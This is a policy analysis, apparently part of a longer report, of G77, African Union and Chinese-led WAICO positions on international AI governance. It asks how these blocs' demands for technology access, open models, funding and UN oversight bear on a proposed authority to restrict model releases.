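That wording exempts China, which both the G77 and China itself treat as a developing country. The request therefore falls mainly on the United States, Europe and Japan, even though Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The exemption probably helps keep the group together, because a demand that China share its technology would be awkward in a statement delivered partly on China's behalf.

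Open weights would meet only part of the G77's demand for technology transfer, which includes know-how. A university that downloads a model can study and adapt it, but does not get the training data, the engineers' experience or the chips needed to make the next one. Even if a government published many models, the G77 could still say that it had transferred too little.

On April 8, the discussion turned to the agenda. The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had proposed grouping the topics into thematic clusters. In its statement, the G77 accepted the clusters, which it thought covered every topic the General Assembly had listed. It also named areas it found missing or neglected, including financing, a proposed Global Fund on AI, the environmental harm from data centers, the effects on jobs and the accountability of technology companies.

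The most confrontational item on the list was unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions and similar pressure that one country applies to another without a Security Council decision. The G77 asked only that the Dialogue discuss how these measures affect developing countries' ability to develop AI and benefit from it.

Open models were not on the list, perhaps because they were already among the Assembly's topics. But capacity building was also among those topics, and the group still asked for more time on how to pay for it. This suggests that financing mattered more to the G77 than open models did.

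In April the group also made practical requests for travel support, information about interpretation and no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small. The same problem would arise in a release authority if its main work took place in several technical committees meeting at once. Many G77 governments would have a vote in the organization but no delegate at some of the meetings where that work was done.

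### Access to foundational models

The Co-Chairs held two preparatory sessions in New York in May, and the G77 spoke at both. Its May 8 statement is the most useful for judging how the group would respond to limits on model releases.

In the statement, the G77 called for better access to "data, computing resources, foundational models, and digital public goods," and said this access must be equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory. Foundational models are the technology that a release authority would control. The G77 also supported "open and inclusive technological ecosystems."

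The G77 did not ask for open weights. "Affordable" suggests it expected somebody to pay, so cheap access to closed models could satisfy much of the request, as with the BRICS wording on accessibility. "Non-discriminatory" is a stricter condition. A company or government that served its allies and refused others would violate it. Altman's proposed forum might also violate it, because access would depend on following the rules, though supporters could answer that rules applying equally to everyone do not discriminate.

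The reference to digital public goods could still include open models, because the ministers had included them in their definition of the term eight months earlier, in paragraph 67. The group did not state this connection, so a delegate would have to remember the earlier definition to make it.

The G77 said that measures limiting technology flows, or placing "undue constraints" on access to knowledge and innovation, risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined." An international ban on publishing certain model weights would clearly limit technology flows. But the G77 asked only that such measures be examined, and "undue" implies that some constraints are acceptable. This is mild language from a group whose ministers had wanted sanctions ended immediately, probably because 134 governments had to agree on the text, including some on good terms with Washington and some that may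 themselves want to control dangerous technology.

The G77 could nonetheless use the passage as a reasonable opening position in a negotiation. It could insist that anyone proposing to restrict a model first show what harm the restriction would do to developing countries. A release authority could meet this demand by requiring a development assessment alongside the safety assessment, though this would slow decisions down.

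### Binding rules for companies, flexibility for governments

In the same statement, the G77 wrote that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." This leaves room for binding international rules, which many governments and most AI companies have been reluctant to accept.

The context narrows the claim somewhat. The sentence appears in a passage on ethics, after concerns about biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. The group then asked for safeguards against discrimination, exclusion and "other potential harms." It did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control, which are the usual reasons for restricting highly capable models. It also did not say whether the binding rules should be international or national.

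The group returned to safety in its May 13 statement on the Co-Chairs' third and fourth clusters. It treated safe and trustworthy AI mainly as a matter of making different countries' rules work together. It said there is no "one-size-fits-all model" for AI governance and opposed standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement." It wanted human oversight wherever AI affects people's rights and well-being, but it didn't say what should happen to dangerous models and again said nothing about open models.

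The objection to unmanageable standards is serious because few governments can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a rule requiring each of them to do so would exclude most of the G77. An international authority could remove this burden by running the tests centrally. But that would give the decision to a body of specialists, and the G77 had said on May 8 that governments must "remain at the core of decision-making."

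The G77 was firmer about companies. It worried that a few countries and corporations hold most AI capabilities, and called for stronger accountability frameworks for the private sector and technology platforms. The two May statements suggest that the group could accept binding rules for large developers but wants flexible ones for governments. A release authority might appeal to it because such a body would mostly constrain a handful of companies in other countries. But several of those companies are Chinese, and China would have to agree before the group could publicly support one.

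On May 8, the G77 also called any approach that sidelines multilateral processes or excludes most of the world's population "neither sustainable nor acceptable." Creating the authority through a treaty that began with only the United States and China on its governing council, as Scher and colleagues propose, would do both.

### The Geneva statement

G77 members can evidently align with the group's statements and still pursue their own priorities. On June 19, the co-chairs of the UN's new Scientific Panel, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the General Assembly. Uruguay spoke for the G77, and two BRICS members endorsed its statement before adding their own points. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) raised the safe use of AI, disability, and data centers' demand for energy and water. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International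 Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador Parvathaneni (2026) said the panel should stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate that governments had given it.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In its statement there, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four priorities. It wanted to make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, covering both training courses and support for universities, regulators and research centers. It also wanted to use "innovative voluntary financing options", make the Dialogue a place where countries find partners and practical help, and get UN agencies to work together more closely.

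The group did not mention open-source models. It also left out several of the sharper points from the spring, including coercive measures, restrictions on technology flows, the Global Fund on AI and the inadequacy of voluntary approaches. The funding it requested was voluntary. The speech shows which requests the group kept when it had to choose, but the omissions do not prove that it had changed its mind, because a speech at a large public opening has to be short and agreeable.

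In its July statement, the G77 predicted that the next AI divide will be about the capacity to shape technology, including the ability to "adapt it to national contexts." Open weights make such adaptation much easier, though the group did not draw that conclusion.

Others at the same meeting did draw it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization that the G77's ministers call the think tank of the countries of the South, asked governments to promote open-source AI. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argued that open-source AI supports local languages, preserves national sovereignty and avoids "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem." The South Centre also wanted mandatory technology transfer and backed the Global Fund. The case for open models was therefore well known to G77 diplomats. Either they could not agree to make it or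 considered other matters more urgent.

Civil society groups in developing countries were more skeptical about what openness can achieve. In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, Lean (2026) reports on a joint statement in which two of their networks pointed out that even open-source models often depend on proprietary infrastructure for hosting and distribution. The networks called for a global facility for public computing power and a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of certain high-risk systems, such as spyware and remote biometric recognition. So some of the strongest critics of American and corporate dominance support international bans, at least on particular uses of AI.

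Governments in general share the G77's emphasis on development. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and IT-Online reports that governments were the only type of contributor to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first. A proposal for a release authority that came mainly from researchers and campaigners would start from different priorities than those of the states whose votes it needed.

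### What the General Assembly created

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are also the best available test of what the G77 can obtain by bargaining over AI. In September 2024, in a UN text called the Global Digital Compact, world leaders agreed in principle to create both. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on the details from January 2025, and Kenya represented the G77 for eight months. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies without a vote, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

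The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selects them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They choose two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year they produce one summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and any shorter briefs they think necessary. They may also update the Assembly up to twice a year.

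The panel works from existing research, and its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The panel can therefore write that open weights make a certain kind of misuse easier, or that they help poorer countries catch up, but it cannot tell governments to restrict or protect open weights.

The Dialogue brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly gave it seven groups of topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and, last on the list, "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models." The G77 did not include this last topic in the demands it published in the early months of the negotiation. A member may have proposed it privately, but the group cannot clearly take credit for it.

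Neither body can make rules, inspect developers, demand access to models or punish anyone. Both are limited to non-military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that negotiators made this restriction explicit in the draft of June 24, 2025. The bodies also have almost no budget of their own, since the Assembly told the Secretariat to support them from existing resources and asked donors for voluntary contributions to cover travel. Governments could use the panel's findings to justify a release authority and could discuss one at the Dialogue, but they would need a separate decision to create it.

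### What the G77 wanted and what it got

The G77 had asked for bodies that governments would control much more closely. In its first statement in the talks, in January 2025, it called for a "strong intergovernmental foundation." In February it proposed a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments form the plenary and approve the main summaries of the scientists' work. By March 14 it was objecting to specific ideas in the negotiators' paper, and it "strongly" rejected two of them: a committee to select the experts and a Dialogue that would combine existing meetings.

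| Issue | What the G77 asked for in early 2025 | What resolution 79/325 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the panel | A plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states | 40 independent experts, who elect their own co-chairs |
| Choice of experts | No selection committee | Selection by the Secretary-General, appointment by the Assembly |
| Balance | Fair representation of the Global South at all levels | Geographical balance, a limit of two experts per country or employer, and one co-chair from a developing country |
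| Research | Power to commission studies, with quarterly digests and special reports | One annual summary of existing research, with optional briefs |
| Form of the Dialogue | A separate track for governments | One meeting for all participants, with a segment for governments |
| Place | No annual change of location | Alternation between Geneva and New York |
| Result of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks | A summary by the Co-Chairs |
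| Capacity building | Fellowships or training programs run through the panel | A topic for discussion, and encouragement to UN agencies |
| Future | No high-level review | A possible decision on whether to continue, during a review of the Global Digital Compact |

The G77 did best on representation and worst on control and results. The limit of two experts per country is especially valuable, because a panel chosen purely by scientific reputation would probably have been full of Americans, Britons and Chinese. But governments do not run the panel, and the Dialogue does not have to recommend anything.

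A late change took the Dialogue further from what the group wanted. The June 2025 draft would have asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint diplomats to lead consultations on an AI governance resolution. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the next draft, in July, dropped this request. In the adopted text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will instead consult governments on "common understandings" about priority areas. Even a resolution would not have been binding, but it would have given governments an agreed text to build on.

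In its statement on the day of the adoption, August 26, 2025, the group said it was "pleased to join consensus" but warned against mistaking its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It listed strong provisions on capacity building first, followed by a meaningful part in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. By that standard, the group did poorly. The capacity-building provisions contain no new money, governments' nominations get only "due consideration," and the Dialogue's outcome is a summary.

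The G77 has enough members to win a simple majority in the Assembly on its own, so it can create a UN body without the rich countries' consent. It could have passed a tougher text, but it probably settled because the countries with the money, the chips and most of the leading companies might have ignored a tougher one.

There is also a reason to welcome the G77's failure to win government control of the panel. Governments with large AI industries could have used that control to press for weaker findings about their own companies' models. The independent panel has already been useful to the G77, which cited the panel's preliminary report in Geneva as scientific confirmation that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated.

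### The vote on the panel's members

The consensus ended on February 12, 2026, when the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the Assembly and the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She urged the organization not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition, though the panel can do neither.

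Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted the call for a vote. In its statement that day, the group backed the list of experts and repeated its call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries and respect sovereignty. The Assembly then appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the G77 but did not vote with the group, and the UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from either. Ukraine, which is not a member, supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It said the expert had links to Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

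Only two of the G77's 134 members defected, but 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote at all. Even if every vote in favor had come from a G77 country, at least a dozen of the group's members would have been missing. The Republic reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favor, so the true number of absent G77 members must be considerably higher. Absence is weak evidence of dissent, since some missions are tiny and countries that fall too far behind on their UN dues lose their vote. Absences would still matter in a close vote over a release authority, because the group could not count on all 134 members to vote.

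The vote was also easy, because the only drawback for a government of supporting a list of scientists was some irritation in Washington, and the European Union was on the same side. The G77 has yet to stay united in a recorded vote on AI that would have required its members to give up access to chips, investment or models.

### The Co-Chairs' summary and the next round

According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Its formal result was the summary by the Co-Chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it records what the two ambassadors heard and does not commit anyone.

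An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Co-Chairs saw "emerging convergence." The first is that AI holds great promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

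The four do not include open models, although the Assembly had made them a topic for the meeting, or any restriction on advanced models. Choices about openness were still part of the background in Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries that depend on foreign technology as facing difficult choices between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. On that view, many governments care about open weights as part of a decision about which power to depend on, and some G77 members would see a joint position in favor of open weights as support for China.

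The first two areas cover concerns the G77 shares, especially the idea that access is not enough without capacity. But the Co-Chairs' wording is softer than the group's. They spoke of "access to relevant technologies and resources" where the G77 had asked for technology transfer. In the fourth area, they described the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" for inclusive, multistakeholder work, a much smaller role than the G77 wants. The group wants the UN to have a central role and governments to make the decisions.

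The widest disagreement on record between states is still over whether the UN should work on AI governance at all, a dispute that surfaced in February. The United States and the G77 are so far apart on this that they have hardly begun to argue about which models anyone may publish.

The G77's foreign ministers met again on September 25, 2026, and adopted a new declaration. The opening of the *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) repeats the previous year's text almost word for word, with the UN's age changed from 80 to 81. Reusing language saves 134 governments from negotiating it again. It also makes old phrases useful, because a delegate defending open models can cite the 2025 definition of digital public goods as something the whole group has already accepted.

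The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. During its Co-Chairs' consultations on common understandings, the G77 can again ask for the shared frameworks it failed to get in 2025, and say whether they should cover the release of models. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

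## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

African governments make many of their requests on AI through the G77, but a year before the BRICS leaders met in Rio, they also agreed on the AU's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a development plan that runs to 2030. In it, the AU asked for open data, warned against dependence on foreign technology and proposed a board to review large AI systems. The strategy does not mention open models, which appear only in a later declaration that 52 African states signed in Kigali in 2025.

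### What the AU adopted in 2024

The idea for the strategy dates from 2019, when an AU communications committee meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, requested a working group to study "a common African stance on AI," among other tasks. The AU Commission drafted the strategy after online consultations in April 2024, with technical help from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. The Executive Council, which represents all 55 member states (Akana and King'ori, *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*), adopted it in Accra at its session of July 18 and 19, 2024 (African Union, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2024).

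The strategy's timetable is slow. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, governments and the AU were to write national strategies and rules, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin only in 2028. As of late 2026, it is too early to judge the projects, but the preparations should be nearly complete.

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. The main text adds governance as a sixth. The AU set out 15 areas for action under these headings, ranging from farming and schools to technical standards and Africa's role in global AI governance.

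The AU asked its Commission for a five-year implementation plan, African-led research on AI's risks, new sources of finance and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Member states were to write national strategies, train and keep specialists, raise money at home and develop flexible rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems." Regional economic communities, such as the East African Community, were to encourage investment and join a coordination mechanism overseen by the Commission. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that a draft strategy was before the Community's ministers in November.

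The main argument for the strategy is economic growth, but some of the figures behind it are questionable. The Continental AI Strategy cites an estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP." Elsewhere it puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44% of GDP.

### Open data and dependence on foreign technology

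The AU called for open data throughout the strategy. It wanted governments to publish more of their data, share non-personal data across borders and build regional data pools for subjects such as climate change. The aim was to give developers the African data they need to build AI that works on African farms and in African hospitals, since most public and private data on the continent remains inaccessible. The AU limited its call for openness because it also wanted personal data protected.

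The Continental AI Strategy also warns that most data on the African population is already available to "a handful of companies." More open data would help African start-ups, but those companies could use it too, and probably faster. The AU did not explain how to open data to start-ups without giving more to those companies.

The Continental AI Strategy mentions open-source software once, when it suggests that young children learn to use "basic open source or robotics." It does not mention models that anyone can download, although Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models for some time. The strategy may reflect a view of AI as mainly something countries would build from their own data.

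Several of the AU's aims would nonetheless be hard to reach without open-weight models. The Continental AI Strategy warns that the spread of English-language models threatens Africa's linguistic diversity, and it calls for investment in AI that works in local and indigenous languages. It also acknowledges that most African countries lack powerful computers with advanced graphics processors. In 2023, Africa had fewer than 100 of the world's 5,364 large data centers, or 1.8%. A university with one modest server could realistically build a capable Hausa model only if someone had published an open-weight model it could adapt.

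The AU was firmer about foreign suppliers in principle than in its recommendations. It argued that AI in Africa should depend primarily on African governments and companies for investment, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities." It also warned that outside influence through foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties. But it advised the public sector to partner with companies to gain access to advanced technology, and in practice these would often be foreign companies.

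Data sovereignty, meaning control over a country's own data, causes a similar difficulty. The AU wanted African countries to be able to "self-manage their data and AI." But in its passage on computing, the Continental AI Strategy named data sovereignty rules, along with poor bandwidth, as a reason African researchers struggle to use computers abroad. Open weights would ease this problem a little, because a hospital could run the model locally instead of sending patient records to a company's server, though it would still need a server to run the model on.

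### Risks and a board to review large systems

The risks listed in the strategy are mostly social. They include bias, loss of privacy, unemployment, disinformation, the misuse of indigenous knowledge, and data centers' demand for electricity and water. The security section adds cyberattacks, fraud, threats to critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons. It also describes a feedback loop in which a military AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its defenses, and the other does the same.

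In the Continental AI Strategy, the African Union asked its Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI." This goes further than the G77's statements, which leave out such dangers altogether. But the strategy does not discuss biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, and the AU did not say what position the Commission should take in the debates.

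In the strategy's security section, the AU wrote that AI systems in Africa must be safe and secure, which means that "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them." A bank can meet this standard for a system on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the weights. The AU was probably thinking of hackers who break into a system rather than of publication, but supporters of a release authority could accurately quote the sentence when arguing against open weights.

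The AU's proposed governance actions also include a body resembling such an authority, an independent regional AI Ethics Board. The board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies. It would do so before development, and so before any decision about publishing weights.

The proposal is a single bullet point. It does not define "large-scale" or say whether the board could refuse an application or would cover foreign developers. A board that covered only African groups would have very few applications to review, while American and Chinese companies would have little reason to apply unless African governments made approval a condition for selling their products. The board is also missing from the call for action at the front of the strategy, which contains the most urgent requests.

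Even so, African ministers adopted a text that accepts prior review of powerful AI systems. The AU would find it hard to argue later that such review is illegitimate in itself. It could more easily object that a particular authority had no African reviewers or had not considered the effects on African societies.

### How far national policies follow the strategy

AU strategies are not binding, and the Continental AI Strategy leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for implementing it. The AU planned an index of countries' AI readiness and a web page showing their progress, so pressure from other governments is about the strongest means of enforcement.

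The strategy partly describes what AU members were already doing. According to its annex, Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal had stand-alone AI strategies before the AU adopted its own. South Africa, Kenya and Uganda were addressing AI alongside other new technologies at the time.

Rwanda's policy covers many of the same topics, including skills, public services and an "open and secure data ecosystem," but it was published in 2023, a year before the AU's text, so the AU's text cannot explain the similarity. Rwanda also wants to be Africa's AI laboratory and, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*, a host for cloud infrastructure that serves the region and the continent. This national ambition fits less well with continental sharing. Qubit Hub also notes that Nigeria is including computing power in its national strategy, and calls for shared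 clusters and joint purchasing instead of isolated national projects.

Kenya and Egypt issued national AI strategies after the AU issued its own. Kenya's strategy emphasizes data sovereignty and supports the government's economic program, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Egypt published its second strategy in January 2025. It covers 2025 to 2030, the same years as the AU's, and aims for an AI workforce of 30,000 professionals. Both governments did what the AU had asked, but Egypt already had an AI strategy in 2021, and Kenya's emphasis on its own program suggests that domestic politics mattered at least as much as the AU's request.

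The strategy is still aspirational for most members. News Ghana counts fewer than a dozen African countries with comprehensive AI strategies in 2025, the first year of the phase in which all of them were supposed to start writing one. A government without an AI policy is unlikely to have a settled view on who should publish model weights. This could make it easier for AU members to agree on a common position, because few would have to give up an existing one.

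### The Kigali declaration

On April 4, 2025, ministers and officials at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AU, the Smart Africa alliance and 52 countries among the signatories. The only AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

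The signatories promised to "establish a framework for African open data sets and open AI models." This is the clearest commitment to open models by African governments as a group. The AU strategy has no equivalent. Unlike the BRICS leaders in Rio, the signatories did not make their commitment subject to national policies.

However, the promise is in the section on data, and the rest of the sentence concerns collecting and digitizing datasets in health, farming, education and climate. The word "African" seems to apply to the models as well as the data. On that reading, the signatories promised to publish what Africans build and said nothing about whether American or Chinese companies should publish their models. They did not define "open". A government could keep this promise and still support an international ban on releasing the weights of the most capable systems, since no African developer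 currently makes such a system.

The signatories also committed to "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and an African scientific panel. They endorsed an Africa AI Council, which would help shape the continent's place in the global AI economy.

Smart Africa, not the AU, set up the Africa AI Council. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* describes Smart Africa as an alliance of 40 African countries and a range of partners. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, formally established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The AU Commission has a seat on the board and co-chairs the committee that leads the council.

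The council's eight independent members have different interests in open models. The Herald's *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council* lists executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, and the Gates Foundation's Africa director. Google and Microsoft sell access to proprietary AI. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation had also supported the declaration's launch. The other members include the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded the African language-technology company Lelapa AI. African language technology gains a great deal from models that anyone can adapt. If the council advised governments on a release authority, its members might well disagree.

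### Money announced and money committed

The declaration's best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. In January 2026, nine months after the summit, News Ghana described the fund as "largely on paper." The signatories had set no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable. Many of them have little to contribute. Public debt in Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. News Ghana also reported that a Moroccan government representative was more hopeful, arguing that the fund had at least been costed, which showed serious intent.

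The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have a separate plan called AI 10 Billion. At its launch in February 2026, they aimed to mobilize "up to $10 billion" and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October, the jobs figure had fallen to 25 million. In its update that month, UNDP (2026) described "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, which suggests that much of the money would come from others. The partners planned to start in five countries and were still inviting governments and investors to join.

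| Plan | Amount announced | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, April 2025 | $60 billion | No fund yet, and no agreed contributions |
| United Arab Emirates initiative, 2025 | $1 billion | A government's stated intention to invest |
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, October 2025 | More than $15 million | Funded by the Gates Foundation |
| AI 10 Billion, February 2026 | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Preparing projects and seeking investors |
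| Akinwumi Adesina's fund, November 2026 | $10 billion | A proposal by a former development bank president |

The smallest sum in the table is the only one with a named donor and a project already launched. It is about one four-thousandth of the amount promised in Kigali, and it came from an American foundation, although the AU wanted to rely primarily on African money. The Emirati money would also be foreign, and *UAE Announces $1 Billion Initiative to Expand AI in Africa* (Peyton, 2025) reports that it is meant for AI infrastructure and services. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Adesina's proposal is meant to anchor a wider $50 billion effort, but the proposal does little to show that earlier multibillion-dollar ones will be funded.

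In the same month, the African Development Bank warned that the continent was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*). The shortage of committed funding could affect how African governments bargain over model releases. If a sponsor of a release authority offered even $1 billion for African computing centers, with a signed contract and a delivery date, that would probably exceed what the continental funds have visibly raised. Some governments might accept substantial restrictions in return.

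### The Peace and Security Council and the common position

The Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 member states that handles conflicts, has dealt with AI more persistently than any other AU organ. At a meeting on June 13, 2024, a month before the AU adopted the strategy, it encouraged governments to argue for poorer countries' "equal access" to AI products and services. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the council also called for a Global Compact on AI and told the Commission to prepare a Common African Position "expeditiously."

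The council's ministers first met on AI in March 2025. They again asked for a common position and also requested an African Charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*. On April 16, 2026, nearly two years after the first request, they asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of the position. They also asked it to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, which evidently still did not exist a year after Kigali.

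In 2024, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked for access to other people's AI products. In the council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers went further, stressing the need for Africa "to shape and control its AI technology." They wanted industrial policies that support data localization, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code." Data localization usually means that data must stay in the country where it originated, which would conflict with the AU strategy's call for more data sharing across African borders unless governments treated the whole continent as one territory.

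The demand for source code is the closest any AU organ has come to demanding openness from foreign developers. It may not achieve that openness, because a model's abilities are in its weights, which the ministers did not mention. They also did not say who should receive the code. Requiring companies to show it to a regulator would be compatible with a release authority, which would have to inspect models anyway, while requiring them to publish it would be closer to open source in the strict sense.

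The delay in the common position puts African countries at a disadvantage at the UN. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva less than three months after the April communiqué. Unless the Commission finished very quickly, African diplomats went there without an agreed negotiating position of their own and had to rely on the G77's statements. Those statements cover money and technology transfer well, but they don't mention Kigali's open models or an African ethics board.

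*Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance's contribution to the Dialogue, argued for a fund for computing power in the Global South and for room for African countries to design their own rules. It also called for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, though it conceded that this would be difficult in the current political climate. The first two requests fit with what African governments have already said. A convention with red lines would bind African governments as well as companies, including on surveillance, and some of those governments would surely resist it.

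### Criticism by African researchers

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu (2026) of Amani Africa, a research organization in Addis Ababa that follows the AU's Peace and Security Council, welcomed the council's April 2026 meeting as more sober than its enthusiastic approach in 2024. They also listed what they thought still needed attention: autonomous weapons and drone warfare, data centers' use of energy and water, the effect of automation on young people's jobs, and a fuller human rights framework covering surveillance and facial recognition.

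The AU has partly addressed this list. In April the ministers raised the "potential weaponization of AI" and meaningful human control, and the continental strategy covers jobs, electricity and water. Dersso and Habu's point about drones is harder to answer, because drones are already a preferred weapon in several African conflicts and the council is the organ responsible for dealing with those conflicts.

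Their warning about fragmentation within the AU matters more for any negotiation over model releases. They want a single framework for AI governance across the AU's institutions. The texts support this warning. The strategy provides for an advisory board, an ethics board and an expert group on peace and security. The Peace and Security Council has its own advisory group and wants a center of excellence and a network of national AI centers. The Kigali signatories added a scientific panel and the Africa AI Council, and there are at least three plans for a continental fund.

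Morocco's foreign minister Nasser Bourita gave a more favorable account at the April meeting. According to Aldar, a Moroccan news site, he said the recommendations of the March 2025 session, which Morocco had chaired, had made significant progress, citing the Kigali declaration and its fund. But governments signed the declaration 15 days after the March session, so its drafters must have done most of the work beforehand, and the council was still asking the Commission to set up the fund.

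It is also unclear who would speak for Africa if talks on a release authority began. The AU strategy has the Commission lead in global AI debates. But in February 2026 the Assembly of heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's Champion for AI and digital health, and Kagame chairs the board that created the Africa AI Council. Ethiopia's membership of BRICS and the G77 gives Abiy an advantage, but he would first need an African position to argue for there, and Egypt would have to accept it.

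## The World AI Cooperation Organization: who joined and who stayed out

Ten African governments joined a new AI organization led by China while the AU was apparently still working on its common position. They and 19 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and eight more countries signed about two weeks later. WAICO's membership is one of the better tests of how united the three blocs are, because each government has to decide for itself whether to join, whereas it can go along with a BRICS or G77 declaration simply by not objecting. Membership is much weaker evidence of what the blocs' members think of open models.

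### From proposal to signature

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. The Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. In the plan, the government invited other countries, companies and research institutions to cooperate, including through a cross-border open-source community, according to Zhang and Chen (2025) in *China issues action plan for global AI governance*.

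Both proposals followed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

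Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Economic or technology ministers signed for some other countries, including Kazakhstan's minister for AI and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His approval was valuable to China because the BRICS leaders had insisted in Rio that governments avoid duplicating the UN's work.

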